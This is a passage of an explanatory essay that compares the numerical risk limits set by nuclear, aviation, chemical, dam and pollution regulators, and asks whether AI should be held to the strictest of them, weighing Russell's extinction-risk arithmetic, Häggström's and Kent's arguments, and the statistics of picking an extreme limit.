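# Should AI be held to the strictest risk limit already in force elsewhere?

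## How regulators limit risk, and how far their limits differ

Regulators of dangerous technologies often write down how much risk they will accept. A nuclear regulator may want a reactor to suffer severe core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. An aviation regulator may want an aircraft's systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of flight. Similar figures exist for chemical plants, dams, rockets, dykes and air pollution, and they sometimes differ by factors of many thousands. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no such numerical limit.

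One proposal is to hold AI to the strictest risk limit already in force anywhere. Judging it requires comparing limits carefully, because similar figures can measure very different things.

### Limits, goals and "reasonably practicable"

A risk limit states the highest probability of a given harm, per unit of time or activity, that a regulator will accept. A risk goal is a level that the regulator aims for but does not require operators to meet. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call limits "risk thresholds" and contrast them with the capability thresholds that AI developers have adopted. Capability thresholds are levels of AI ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards, and they do not specify a probability of harm.

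The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a goal of keeping each reactor's core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance of severe damage to its core, below 1 in 10,000. *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey that Brian Ehrhart and three colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories wrote for the US rail regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, states explicitly that this goal is not a requirement. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of four industries meant to inform AI policy, incorrectly describes it as something the NRC requires operators to demonstrate. Finland and France impose a regulatory limit ten times stricter, according to the Sandia survey.

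Many regulators also want operators to reduce risk below the numerical limit. Under the rule "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), an operator must keep reducing risk until the cost of the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Nuclear safety has a similar rule, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which usually applies to the dose of radiation that people receive.

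British regulators combine ALARP with two numerical thresholds. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the government's safety regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and the Health and Safety Executive (1988) did so. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still uses the resulting scheme. In the consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these thresholds, the risk is tolerable if the operator has made it ALARP.

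The legally binding duty is ALARP, which comes from an Act of 1974. ONR tells its inspectors that the numerical framework, including both figures, "has no legal status". A plant whose risk exceeds the upper figure can keep running for a while if its operator shows that no reasonably practicable step would cut the risk in the short term and has a clear plan for cutting it later.

### Risk to one person, risk of one disaster

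Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills one exposed person. Societal risk is the yearly chance that one event kills at least a given number of people. Regulators often limit both, because an activity can be low on one and high on the other. An oil pipeline that avoids cities may have a low societal risk but still expose the residents of one village on its route to a high individual risk. A factory whose worst accident could reach a whole city may add almost nothing to any one resident's risk but still have a real chance of killing thousands at once.

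Regulators usually limit societal risk with an FN curve, a line giving the highest accepted yearly frequency (F) of events that kill N or more people. The more deaths, the rarer the event has to be. The Federal Railroad Administration survey gives Hong Kong's line for hazardous sites as F = 10⁻³/N, which allows an event that kills 10 or more people at most once in 10,000 years, and one that kills 100 or more at most once in 100,000 years. The Dutch line for fixed sites is F = 10⁻³/N², which allows an event that kills 10 or more people at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 or more at most once in 10 million years.

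Take an invented chemical plant with three possible accidents. One would kill 5 people and has a yearly chance of 100 in a million. Another would kill 50, at 10 in a million, and the worst would kill 500, at 1 in a million. Because F counts events with N *or more* deaths, the frequencies add up from the worst accident backwards:

- 500 or more deaths: 1 in a million
- 50 or more deaths: 11 in a million
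- 5 or more deaths: 111 in a million

Hong Kong's line allows 2, 20 and 200 in a million at those three points, so the plant passes, though its owner must still reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The Dutch line allows 0.4 in a million at 50 deaths and 0.004 in a million at 500. The plant fails the Dutch test because its risk is about 27 times the limit at 50 deaths and 250 times the limit at 500.

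### Some limits side by side

The table below lists eleven figures with their units and legal force. The rocket launch figures come from *Safety criteria*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR). The dam figure comes from the guidelines of the US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns many of the large dams in the American West. The flood figure comes from the Dutch government's 2017 flood policy, and the two air pollutant figures come from the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 1989 rule on benzene.

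| Activity | Figure | Counted per | Legal force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems, US: failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion | flight-hour | Guidance on how to meet a binding rule | Koessler and colleagues |
| Rocket launch, US | 1 in 10,000 expected casualties among the public; 1 in a million for any one person | launch | Binding | eCFR |
| Hazardous sites, Netherlands: death of one person | 1 in a million | year | Binding | Federal Railroad Administration |
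| Nuclear sites, UK: death of one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 (unacceptable above); 1 in a million (broadly acceptable below) | year | Guidance to inspectors | ONR |
| Nuclear sites, UK: accident killing 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 (unacceptable above); 1 in 10 million (broadly acceptable below) | year | Guidance to inspectors | ONR |
| Reactors, US: core damage | 1 in 10,000 | reactor-year | Aim | Federal Railroad Administration |
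| Reactors, US: prompt death of a person nearby | 1 in 2 million | year | Aim | Federal Railroad Administration |
| Reactors, US: large radioactive release | 1 in a million | reactor-year | Aim, proposed in 1986 | Behrens and Özcan |
| Dams, US Bureau of Reclamation | 1 in 1,000 expected deaths | dam per year | Aim | Bureau of Reclamation |
| Floods, Netherlands: death of one person | 1 in 100,000 | year | Aim for 2050, behind binding dyke standards | Dutch flood policy |
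| Air pollutants, US: cancer | About 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person; 1 in a million for as many people as possible | lifetime | Benchmark for writing binding rules | EPA |

In the American nuclear rows, the figure of 1 in 2 million comes from the NRC's quantitative health objectives, under which a plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby people's risk of accidental death and of death from cancer. When the NRC set this policy in the 1980s, an American's yearly risk of dying in any kind of accident was about 5 in 10,000, and 0.1% of that is 5 in 10 million, or 1 in 2 million. The figure of 1 in a million for a large release is called the large release goal, and supporters of a strict limit for AI most often have this figure in mind.

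Only two of the table's eleven rows, those for American rocket launches and Dutch hazardous sites, give binding numerical limits on risk. Aviation comes close, because its binding rule requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" and the guidance gives a number for that phrase. The rest, including every nuclear figure, are aims, benchmarks or advice to inspectors.

The units of a limit matter as much as its legal force. Aviation's figure of 1 in a billion applies to each flight hour, and an airliner might fly 3,000 hours in a year. A single type of failure exactly at that figure would then have a 3 in a million chance of striking the airliner that year. Per machine, that is laxer than the large release goal of 1 in a million a year, although a large release could contaminate a region, while the aviation figure concerns the loss of one aircraft. The launch rule caps each person's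 risk of death or serious injury at 1 in a million per launch, so someone living beside a pad with 100 launches a year could in principle face a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. ONR starts to call a risk of death to the public unacceptable at that level. The EPA's figures look stricter when converted to yearly risks, because a cancer risk of 1 in a million over a 70-year life is only about 1 in 70 million a year.

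### How wide the spread is

Limits stated in different units can be compared by fixing the harm and asking how often each regulator would accept it. Koessler and colleagues did this with the Sandia team's results. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, they found that accepted yearly frequencies ranged from 1 in a million down to 1 in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference.

Those endpoints are somewhat unreliable. The 1 in 100 billion is the Swiss line below which a risk counts as negligible, and Switzerland calls a risk unacceptable only above 1 in a billion. For the other endpoint, Koessler and colleagues cite the British criteria for transporting dangerous goods, but the formula for the British negligible line in the Federal Railroad Administration survey, F = 10⁻⁴/N, gives 1 in 10 million for 1,000 deaths. A cleaner comparison uses only the lines above which a risk is unacceptable.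 For 1,000 deaths, these range from 1 in 10,000 a year for British transport to 1 in a billion for Swiss installations and Dutch fixed sites, which is again a 100,000-fold spread.

Part of the gap between the British and Swiss limits still comes from the units they use. Britain applies its limit to whole communities beside a road, railway or port, while Switzerland applies its limit to a single installation or to 100 metres of road tunnel. Ten kilometres of tunnel contain a hundred such stretches, each with its own allowance, so adding those up would shrink the gap a hundredfold and leave a factor of a thousand to explain.

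Limits on individual risk vary much less. In the survey's list of jurisdictions with a single limit for the public, the most common limit is 1 in a million a year. Nine entries set exactly that, including Malaysia's limit for residential areas and the US Department of Defense's limit for handling explosives. The outliers range from 1 in 20,000 for new facilities in Queensland to about 1 in 70 million for some American rules on cancer risk.

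These are probably not nine independent judgements. Koessler and colleagues think that most regulators copied other industries and countries, and that the shared figure may be the result. If they are right, the cluster reflects how regulators work more than how much risk people ought to bear.

### Three complaints about inconsistency

People who call these limits inconsistent can mean three different things, and fixing one kind of inconsistency may leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

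The simplest complaint, and an old one, is that regulators set different probability limits for the same harm. In *Use of Comparative Risk Methods in Regulatory and Common Law* (1987), Baram pointed out that several US agencies, acting under different statutes, could set different limits for the same toxic chemical, leaving workers, consumers and a factory's neighbours with different degrees of protection. He thought this gave the agencies' decisions "an aura of arbitrariness".

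A second complaint is that societies spend far more to save a life in some fields than in others. Regulators can't resolve both complaints at once, except by luck. Suppose that making aircraft safer is cheap and making dams safer is expensive. If regulators stop at the same cost per life saved in both fields, aircraft will end up with a stricter limit, but if they insist on the same limit, they will have to spend more per life saved on dams.

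Regulators also differ in how strictly they limit large accidents, which is reflected in the slope of the FN curve. On a 1/N line, an accident with ten times the deaths has to be ten times rarer, so that frequency multiplied by deaths stays constant. On a 1/N² line, it has to be a hundred times rarer. According to the Federal Railroad Administration survey, guidelines for the chemical industry usually regard the 1/N slope as risk-neutral, while the International Maritime Organization recommends the same slope as an expression of risk aversion. Hong Kong and Belgium go further and permit no accident with more than 1,000 deaths, a required frequency of zero that the survey notes may be difficult to prove.

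The slope matters more as the accident gets bigger. At 10 deaths, the Hong Kong and Dutch lines differ by a factor of ten. If both are extended to a million deaths, far beyond the range their regulators drew them for, Hong Kong's formula gives a limit of 1 in a billion a year and the Dutch formula gives 1 in a million billion. Much of the worry about AI concerns harm on that scale or larger, where the choice of slope would outweigh most other differences between countries' rules.

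Ehrhart's team faced a smaller version of the AI question when American railways wanted to carry liquefied natural gas as fuel and cargo. The team found no risk limits made for that purpose, so they started from an industry standard for fixed natural gas plants, which puts the FN line at 10⁻³/N. They argued that the standard was suitable because a committee of experts had agreed on it and it lay in the middle of the range they had surveyed. They tightened the part that lets the general public bear more risk than people in schools, hospitals and prisons, who are hard to evacuate. Because a derailment gives nobody time to evacuate, the team recommended that the Federal Railroad Administration automatically accept only risks low enough for a hospital, meaning a yearly chance of death below 3 in 10 million for any one person. Between that figure and 5 in 100,000, the regulator may accept a risk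 that is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), but not for people in places like schools, hospitals and prisons. Above 5 in 100,000, the risk is unacceptable for everyone.

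## The case for holding AI to the strictest existing limit

Ehrhart's team took its anchor, the existing limit from which it built a new one, from the middle of the range. For AI, one could take the anchor from the strict end instead. Written out in full, the argument for doing so has five premises and a conclusion:

1. People who face similar risks deserve similar protection.
2. Existing limits give people very different protection from similar risks.
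3. The strict limits show how much safety a society demands once it has looked closely at a danger.
4. The lax limits are lax because safety was expensive, because the rules are old or because an industry lobbied for them.
5. The worst outcomes of AI are at least as bad as any harm that the existing limits cover.
6. So AI should meet at least the strictest of those limits.

Premise 1 is a moral claim that is fairly easy to accept because it leaves open what makes two risks similar. Someone who thinks airline passengers choose their risk, while a reactor's neighbours do not, can accept the premise and still want different limits for planes and reactors.

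Premise 2 is empirical and mostly true. The 100,000-fold spread for accidents with 1,000 deaths is partly due to differing units, so Baram's example of a toxic chemical that several US agencies could limit differently is more convincing.

Historians could test the historical claims in premises 3 and 4 by looking at how each regulator set its limit. But both premises also rest on a moral claim, that a limit shaped by cost is a worse guide than one set without considering cost. An economist might reply that a society hasn't looked closely at a danger until it has counted what safety costs.

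Premise 5 is partly an empirical claim about what AI could do, and people disagree about that. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about extinction than about people using AI to oppress and kill others. Few people dispute the moral part, that the death of everyone would be worse than a reactor accident.

Someone could accept all five premises without accepting the conclusion, because the burden of moving the laxer regimes to the strictest limit might outweigh the benefits. Which limit is the strictest is also unclear, since the Dutch and Swiss lines set a maximum frequency for 1,000 deaths that is a thousand times lower than the large release goal.

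Hardly anyone defends the whole list. Writers who compare AI with nuclear plants or aircraft mostly rely on premise 5 and don't mention that existing limits differ. The list also combines three arguments that need different premises. The first is that a strict limit is evidence of what people want after careful thought. The second, based only on the stakes, is that a society has even more reason to demand a reactor's level of safety from a technology that might kill everyone. The third and most modest is that the strictest limit should be the default, which a developer may depart from with good reasons.

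### Strictness as evidence

The argument from evidence depends on premises 3 and 4. Suppose that people, after careful thought, would accept a yearly chance of 1 in a million for some harm. The dam regulator settles for 1 in 10,000 because rebuilding old dams is expensive, the chemicals regulator settles for 1 in 100,000 after lobbying, and only the nuclear regulator sets its limit at 1 in a million. An outsider trying to learn what risk people would accept should then look at the strictest limit, because an average of the three would be far too lax.

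If a fourth regulator, frightened by a recent accident, set a limit of 1 in 100 million, the strictest figure would be a hundred times stricter than anything people would want on reflection. So the inference works only if nearly all the pressures on regulators push towards laxity. Koessler and colleagues suspect that some limits were copied, which would also weaken the inference, because a copied figure may not be based on a close look at the activity it now governs.

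Britain's nuclear figures are a problem for premise 3 because closer scrutiny did not produce a stricter number. They go back to a public inquiry into a single power station, which is about as closely as a society ever examines a technology. Yet the level that ONR calls unacceptable for a member of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, is a hundred times laxer than the binding Dutch limit for hazardous sites. The ALARP duty may make the plants much safer than that level requires.

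This is the only one of the three arguments that depends on regulators being inconsistent, and it has the fewest defenders. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has come close to a consistency argument at least once. According to Stellar Moments' webinar summary, *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he complained that AI companies reject any numerical requirement, saying they don't know how to comply with one. He said that this excuse "wouldn't go down too well" for nuclear power stations, medicines, buildings or aeroplanes. That is a good reason for AI to have some limit, as those technologies do, but not yet a reason to pick the strictest.

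### Russell's calculation

Russell's main argument is from the stakes, and he has put numbers on it. The fullest version is in an interview from late 2025, which a blog has reposted, by Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. It goes as follows:

- Suppose people think that the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year.
- Extinction is worse, so its acceptable chance must be lower. Russell puts it at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year.
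- The heads of AI companies put the actual danger much higher. The interview gives 10% for Sundar Pichai of Google, 20% for Elon Musk of xAI and 25% for Dario Amodei of Anthropic.
- AI systems are therefore "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

The nuclear figure of 1 in 10 million doesn't match any official limit on meltdowns. The closest official measure is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for core damage, which is 1 in 10,000, or a thousand times laxer. Its goal for large releases is 1 in a million, which is ten times laxer. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation does use 1 in 10 million, but only as its "broadly acceptable" level for accidents that kill 100 or more people, and a meltdown may not kill anyone.

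Russell seems to have used the same number elsewhere. *AI safety concerns highlighted at New Delhi summit* also gives 1 in 10 million a year and describes it as a requirement of nuclear safety standards, though this is a news report and so a weaker source than a transcript.

Russell has justified a similar extinction limit differently on other occasions. In pre-trial testimony for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, given on 2 December 2025, he said that the human race would accept a risk "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he based this on the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. He repeated the figure of 1 in 100 million in the webinar. In an interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), he said that the acceptable level for extinction was probably "zero". Apart from that answer, his limit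 stays roughly the same while its justification changes, which suggests that he is estimating what people would tolerate and using the nuclear figure to illustrate it.

Russell also makes the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown without explaining the factor. Most FN curves would make it far stricter if someone extended them to eight billion deaths.

The AI percentages also need careful interpretation. Most have no time frame, while Russell's limit is yearly, and many are conditional. In Gardels, *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell says the executives give a 10, 20, 25 or even 50% chance of extinction *if* they succeed in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at every kind of mental work. Russell told Handelsblatt that he saw about a 25% chance of the necessary breakthroughs arriving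 before the investment bubble bursts. On that estimate, a conditional risk of 10% would be about 2.5% in the near term. Amodei's 25% was for catastrophic harm to humanity, which is broader than extinction. Russell testified that he couldn't say where the widely quoted estimates come from.

His final ratio doesn't follow from his figures either. Dividing 10% by 1 in 100 million gives 10 million, and dividing 25% by 1 in a billion gives 250 million. His ratio of "100,000 to a million times" would be right if a 10% risk were spread evenly over a century, or 0.1% a year, but he mentions no such period in the interview.

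An estimate that covers a fixed period allows a better comparison with Russell's limit. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a public panic over researchers' estimates. That same month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, Franzen reports. That is about 1% a year, or between a million and 10 million times Russell's limit.

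The calculation is sloppy, but correcting it doesn't help the AI companies much. If we replace Russell's nuclear figure with the NRC's core damage goal and keep his factor of 10 to 100, the extinction limit becomes 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million a year. A risk of 1% a year would still be at least 1,000 times the limit.

The argument from stakes doesn't depend on choosing a strict limit. The most lenient limit for an accident with 1,000 deaths, the British one for transporting dangerous goods, is 1 in 10,000 a year. If that is the most a society will accept for 1,000 deaths, it should hardly accept more for eight billion, and a risk of 1% a year is a hundred times higher. A comparison with ordinary engineering supports the same conclusion. The American bridge code sets a target failure probability of about 1 in 4,300 over a bridge's 75-year life, and Hubinger's estimate is several hundred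 times higher for a period less than a seventh as long.

If estimates like Hubinger's are even roughly right, AI exceeds every limit in use, and it makes no difference which one regulators adopt. The choice matters to people who think the risk is already small or hope to make it small. A developer that believed its yearly extinction risk was 1 in 50,000 would meet the British transport limit but fail the large release goal, and the argument from stakes alone doesn't show which of the two it should have to meet.

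In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell asks governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, rather than one strict limit for everything an AI system might do wrong. In the webinar, he suggested that an AI system impersonating a human might be tolerable once a month, and reserved the limit of 1 in 100 million a year for extinction.

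### Limits chosen for extinction directly

Others have tried to say how much extinction risk is acceptable without starting from a regulated industry. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) begins with a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5. A new model may do far more good than saving five minutes, but it puts eight billion lives at stake, nobody has reliable probabilities, and Altman has not asked those people for permission. Häggström thinks Altman has an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver.

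He doesn't name an exact limit, but he places it far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He argues that a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would be too small to worry about, because crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe. At 1 in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, a great many for one product. But he won't call that risk forbidden based on expected deaths alone, because decision theorists still disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous harms.

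Häggström also argues that a developer needs democratic consent, from voters who understand the risk and have had a chance to vote on it. He rejects the model of informed consent that doctors use, because giving every person a veto would stop any project that affects many people. None of this depends on what regulators of other industries do, so he should not be counted as a supporter of levelling up.

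The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept an extinction risk of up to 2% from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because at 2% per release, the chance of surviving 35 releases is slightly below one half. Applying the nuclear goal to AI raises the same problem, since that goal is set for each reactor and AI has no obvious equivalent of a reactor.

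The best-known precedent comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some of its physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, reportedly set a limit in advance. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who recalled their conversation in 1959, he would have abandoned the project if the calculated chance had exceeded about three in a million, but it was slightly lower.

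Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, said in 1976 that there had never been such a probability, because ignition was impossible. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* concludes that Compton probably did set the limit, since he lived for three years after Buck's article and never disputed it, though this is fairly weak evidence. The two accounts can both be true, because Compton may have chosen a limit before the physics was settled. In their report, the physicists were less certain than Bethe. Häggström points out that they found ignition very unlikely but ended by calling further work on the question highly desirable.

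Compton told Buck that even Nazi slavery would be better than risking "the final curtain on mankind". If he would not accept more than a three-in-a-million chance of that while fearing a Nazi victory, it is hard to see why an AI company should accept more to release a better product. But his limit is not especially strict. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it allowed an expected 7,000 deaths from a single test. It is also 300 times higher than Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million, which covers a whole year.

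The physicist Adrian Kent derived an extinction limit from an existing safety limit. In 1999, some members of the public feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might destroy the planet. One group calculated, in a paper published by CERN, that the chance of one such disaster was at most 2 in 100 million, and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent replied the following year that such a chance was equivalent to 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would allow the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people through, say, a radiation hazard. According to AI Impacts, he scaled up from established radiation tolerances to a limit of 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, or 1 in 10²² if future generations count.

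Kent's reasoning is the most demanding form of the argument from stakes. He took a level of protection that regulators already give people and asked what it implies when everyone is at risk. He didn't claim that radiation rules were right because they were stricter than other rules. He also wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to agree on the limit well in advance, something the AI industry has not arranged.

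| Who | Highest acceptable chance of extinction | Counted per | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | 2 in 100 | AI development as a whole | Personal judgement, given AI's possible benefits |
| Compton, as Buck recalled | 3 in a million | first atomic explosion | Personal judgement in wartime |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | year | What people accept from nuclear plants or asteroids |
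| Kent | 1 in 10¹⁵, or 1 in 10²² with future generations | year | Tolerances for radiation |

Even allowing for the different units, these figures vary vastly more than the limits regulators have set for accidents with 1,000 deaths. People who choose an extinction limit from scratch evidently don't agree, which is a practical reason to start from a limit that others have already agreed on.

### The strictest limit as a default

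*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every AI developer state a "risk tolerance", a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. Ideally, a regulator would set this level through a democratic process, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. Until a regulator does, developers should set their own level after consulting the public. Under the proposal, they must justify and document any significant departure from the norms of other industries, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

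This rule determines who must justify a risk limit, but not what the limit should be. A developer that adopts an established norm needs no special defence, while one that wants to run a thousand times more risk has to publish its reasons. The proposal therefore doesn't depend on premises 3 and 4 being true. Häggström also puts the burden of proof on developers. He thinks they should have to show that a model's risk is small before releasing it, but he gives no existing norm to measure that risk against.

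Campos and colleagues don't say that the default should be the strictest norm, which is a practical problem because regulators set different limits. "Other industries" include British hauliers of dangerous goods as well as Dutch chemical plants, so a developer could adopt the hauliers' looser limit and correctly say that it had followed an established norm. Making the strictest limit the default would prevent this. That default would suit anyone who thinks an overly lax limit would do more damage than an overly strict one, but Campos and colleagues don't make that argument, so a supporter would have to add it.

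The permission to depart from the norm could also leave the norm with no force. Someone who shares Aaronson's hopes for AI could write a cost-benefit analysis that justified a 2% risk of extinction, so it matters who judges the analysis. Campos and colleagues want each company to have board-level oversight of risk decisions and an independent audit function that can challenge them, but without a regulator, nobody outside the company could reject its analysis.

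An AI developer could end up with a risk tolerance far looser than those in other industries. One example, offered only to illustrate the format, is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Such damage might kill nobody. If it killed ten people, though, Hong Kong's limit for hazardous sites would allow it at most once in 10,000 years. A 10% tolerance would then be a thousand times looser than that limit and would need a very good justification.

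A strict default would probably limit what AI systems can do, as well as requiring companies to guard them more carefully. Campos and colleagues want developers to translate their risk tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds. One threshold is for signs of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and the other is for how well the safeguards must work once the model reaches that score. The tolerance and the danger threshold together determine how good the safeguards have to be. But developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks, so in practice capability is the main thing they can adjust. A developer that took the large release goal as its tolerance would have to stop increasing capability before its existing safeguards could no longer keep the risk within 1 in a million a year.

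## The case that the strictest limit is as arbitrary as the rest

A developer that stopped increasing a model's capability to keep risk within 1 in a million a year would give up a lot, and could fairly ask where that number came from. Critics of levelling up, which means moving laxer regimes to the strictest regime's limit, doubt there is a good answer. They think regulators chose the strict limits no more carefully than the lax ones, so a limit's strictness is not evidence that it is right. They can argue this from the history of the numbers, the statistics of picking an extreme, the units, and the existence of rules that allow no risk at all.

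### Numbers that regulators copied

Koessler and colleagues found no good general guidance on how to set a risk limit, so they reviewed the limits in several industries. Regulators seemed to have used three methods. Some looked at risks that people already accept, such as driving. A few weighed costs against benefits. Most copied other industries or countries, though the review wasn't systematic, so "most" is an impression and not a count. Even maritime regulators, the main exception, used aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths in their cost-benefit analysis, because aviation had good statistics and an excellent safety record.

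The best-documented case of copying is the rule that a chemical may add no more than 1 in a million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. Its history starts shortly before Thanksgiving 1959, when inspectors found traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller in the American cranberry crop and the health secretary advised people not to buy any. He then asked the National Cancer Institute to help establish which cancer-causing substances were safe, and at what levels. In 1961, Nathan Mantel, a statistician there, and his colleague Ray Bryan published a method for answering that from animal tests, defining "safe" as a 1 in 100 million chance of cancer. *Excerpt — Mantel & Bryan (1961)* states the figure without deriving it. *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) reports that Mantel explained the choice by saying "We just pulled it out of a hat." Kelly, a toxicology consultant,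 is the only source for that remark, but it is consistent with the excerpt.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) soon needed such a number for meat. A 1958 law barred cancer-causing additives from food, and in 1962 Congress made an exception for drugs given to livestock, provided that no residue would be found in the meat. As instruments improved, chemists found residues that older tests had missed, so the FDA had to decide how small a residue it could ignore. In 1973 it proposed Mantel and Bryan's 1 in 100 million, which it called "arbitrary but conservative". In 1977 it switched to 1 in a million. *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (Merrill 1988), whose author was the agency's chief counsel from 1975 to 1977, recounts that a court threw out the 1977 rule because the FDA had not let the public comment on its changes. The 1 in a million figure entered the regulations in December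 1987 (*FDA "Sensitivity of the Method" final rule*).

Other agencies adopted the number but changed its meaning. The FDA had used it to mean "essentially zero", a risk too low to need further examination. Other officials, especially those cleaning up hazardous waste, came to treat it as the maximum acceptable risk. Kelly compares this to a speed limit. If we couldn't tell whether a car had completely stopped, we might count anything below 1 mile per hour as stationary, but we wouldn't make that the limit on motorways. She asked the White House, the EPA, Greenpeace and many others where the criterion came from. One person guessed that it was the chance of being struck by lightning, and someone at a federal agency told her she shouldn't be asking, but none could cite a source.

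A search for the strictest limit is likely to turn up figures of this kind, such as the Swiss line for negligible risk.

One reply is that a number with a poor origin can still be a good number. Mantel may have had no reason for 1 in 100 million, but the FDA had reasons for 1 in a million and published them in 1979. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* quotes the notice. The agency wanted the highest level that would not significantly increase cancer, so that farmers could use the drugs. It thought the older figure was "unduly limiting" for little gain in health. Kelly reports that the proposal drew only two comments, but the FDA's notice refers to many comments calling the older figure too conservative.

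The reply partly works for livestock drugs. The FDA admitted that it was "difficult to choose" between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and that it chose the first to be on the safe side. Its reasons therefore only narrowed the choice to about a hundredfold range. They also don't necessarily apply elsewhere. Wanting to keep useful drugs on the market doesn't justify any particular limit at a waste site, so a regulator that copies the figure needs its own reasons.

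### The trouble with picking an extreme

Even if regulators never copied each other and each honestly tried to find the right limit, adopting the strictest one would still be a mistake, because it probably came from a regulator who erred towards strictness. Auction winners tend to overpay for a similar reason, since the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated what the item was worth.

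A hypothetical example shows how large the mistake could be. Ten regimes each try to set a sound limit, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so about two thirds of them land within a factor of ten of the sound limit. Averaging the limits would cancel out most of the error. But the strictest of the ten will typically be about 1.54 standard deviations below the sound limit, which makes it 10^1.54, or about 35, times too strict. If the sound limit is 1 in 100,000 a year, the strictest regime will demand about 1 in 3.5 million.

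The overshoot also grows with the number of regimes, from about 7 times with three to about 320 times with a hundred. Someone who surveyed more countries would end up with a stricter limit for AI without learning anything about AI.

A scatter of one order of magnitude is a plausible assumption. Ten regimes with that scatter would span about three orders of magnitude from the laxest to the strictest, which is roughly the gap between the British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths after allowing for their different units. Some of that gap may reflect justified differences between regimes rather than error.

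Defenders of levelling up have a good answer, which is that cost, age and lobbying bias the errors towards laxity, a premise their case already includes. If the typical limit is 35 times too lax, the strictest of ten will be about right. If it is 100 times too lax, even the strictest will be about three times too lax. In this simple model, the strictest limit is a better guide than the average if the typical limit is more than about six times too lax. A factor of six isn't large, and anyone who thinks industries have a strong hold over their regulators will expect the typical limit to be further off than that.

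The evidence is mixed on whether pressure loosens or tightens limits. The FDA loosened its cancer figure a hundredfold after complaints that it was too strict, as defenders of the strictest limit would predict. But Kelly describes pressure in the other direction. The EPA's scientific advisers ranked hazardous waste near the bottom of their list of actual risks to the public, while the agency, following public fears and the money Congress voted, ranked it near the top of its priorities. If such fear produces the strict limits, the strictest one only shows where people were most frightened. Kelly also cites a study by Travis and others of 132 federal decisions, which found that agencies acted as if a risk of about 1 in 10,000 were acceptable, a hundred times the well-known figure of 1 in a million. That could mean that industry had weakened the standard, or that 1 in a million was never sensible.

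The critics' argument about copying weakens this one, because the calculation assumes ten independent judgements. If seven of the ten regimes copied the other three, the strictest limit would overshoot by about 7 times instead of 35, although fewer people would have considered what the limit should be.

### Per hour, per reactor, per model

Which limit is the strictest depends on the units. Aviation's figure for a catastrophic failure is 1 in a billion per flight-hour, and nuclear power's goal for a large radioactive release is 1 in a million per reactor-year. Aviation's number is a thousand times smaller, but it covers an hour rather than a year. Dividing the nuclear goal by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 1.1 in 10 billion per hour, which is nearly nine times stricter than aviation's figure.

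Even that comparison flatters aviation, because its figure covers only one type of failure. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, European guidance for aircraft designers, explains where the figure came from:

1. In the accident record, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight-hours.
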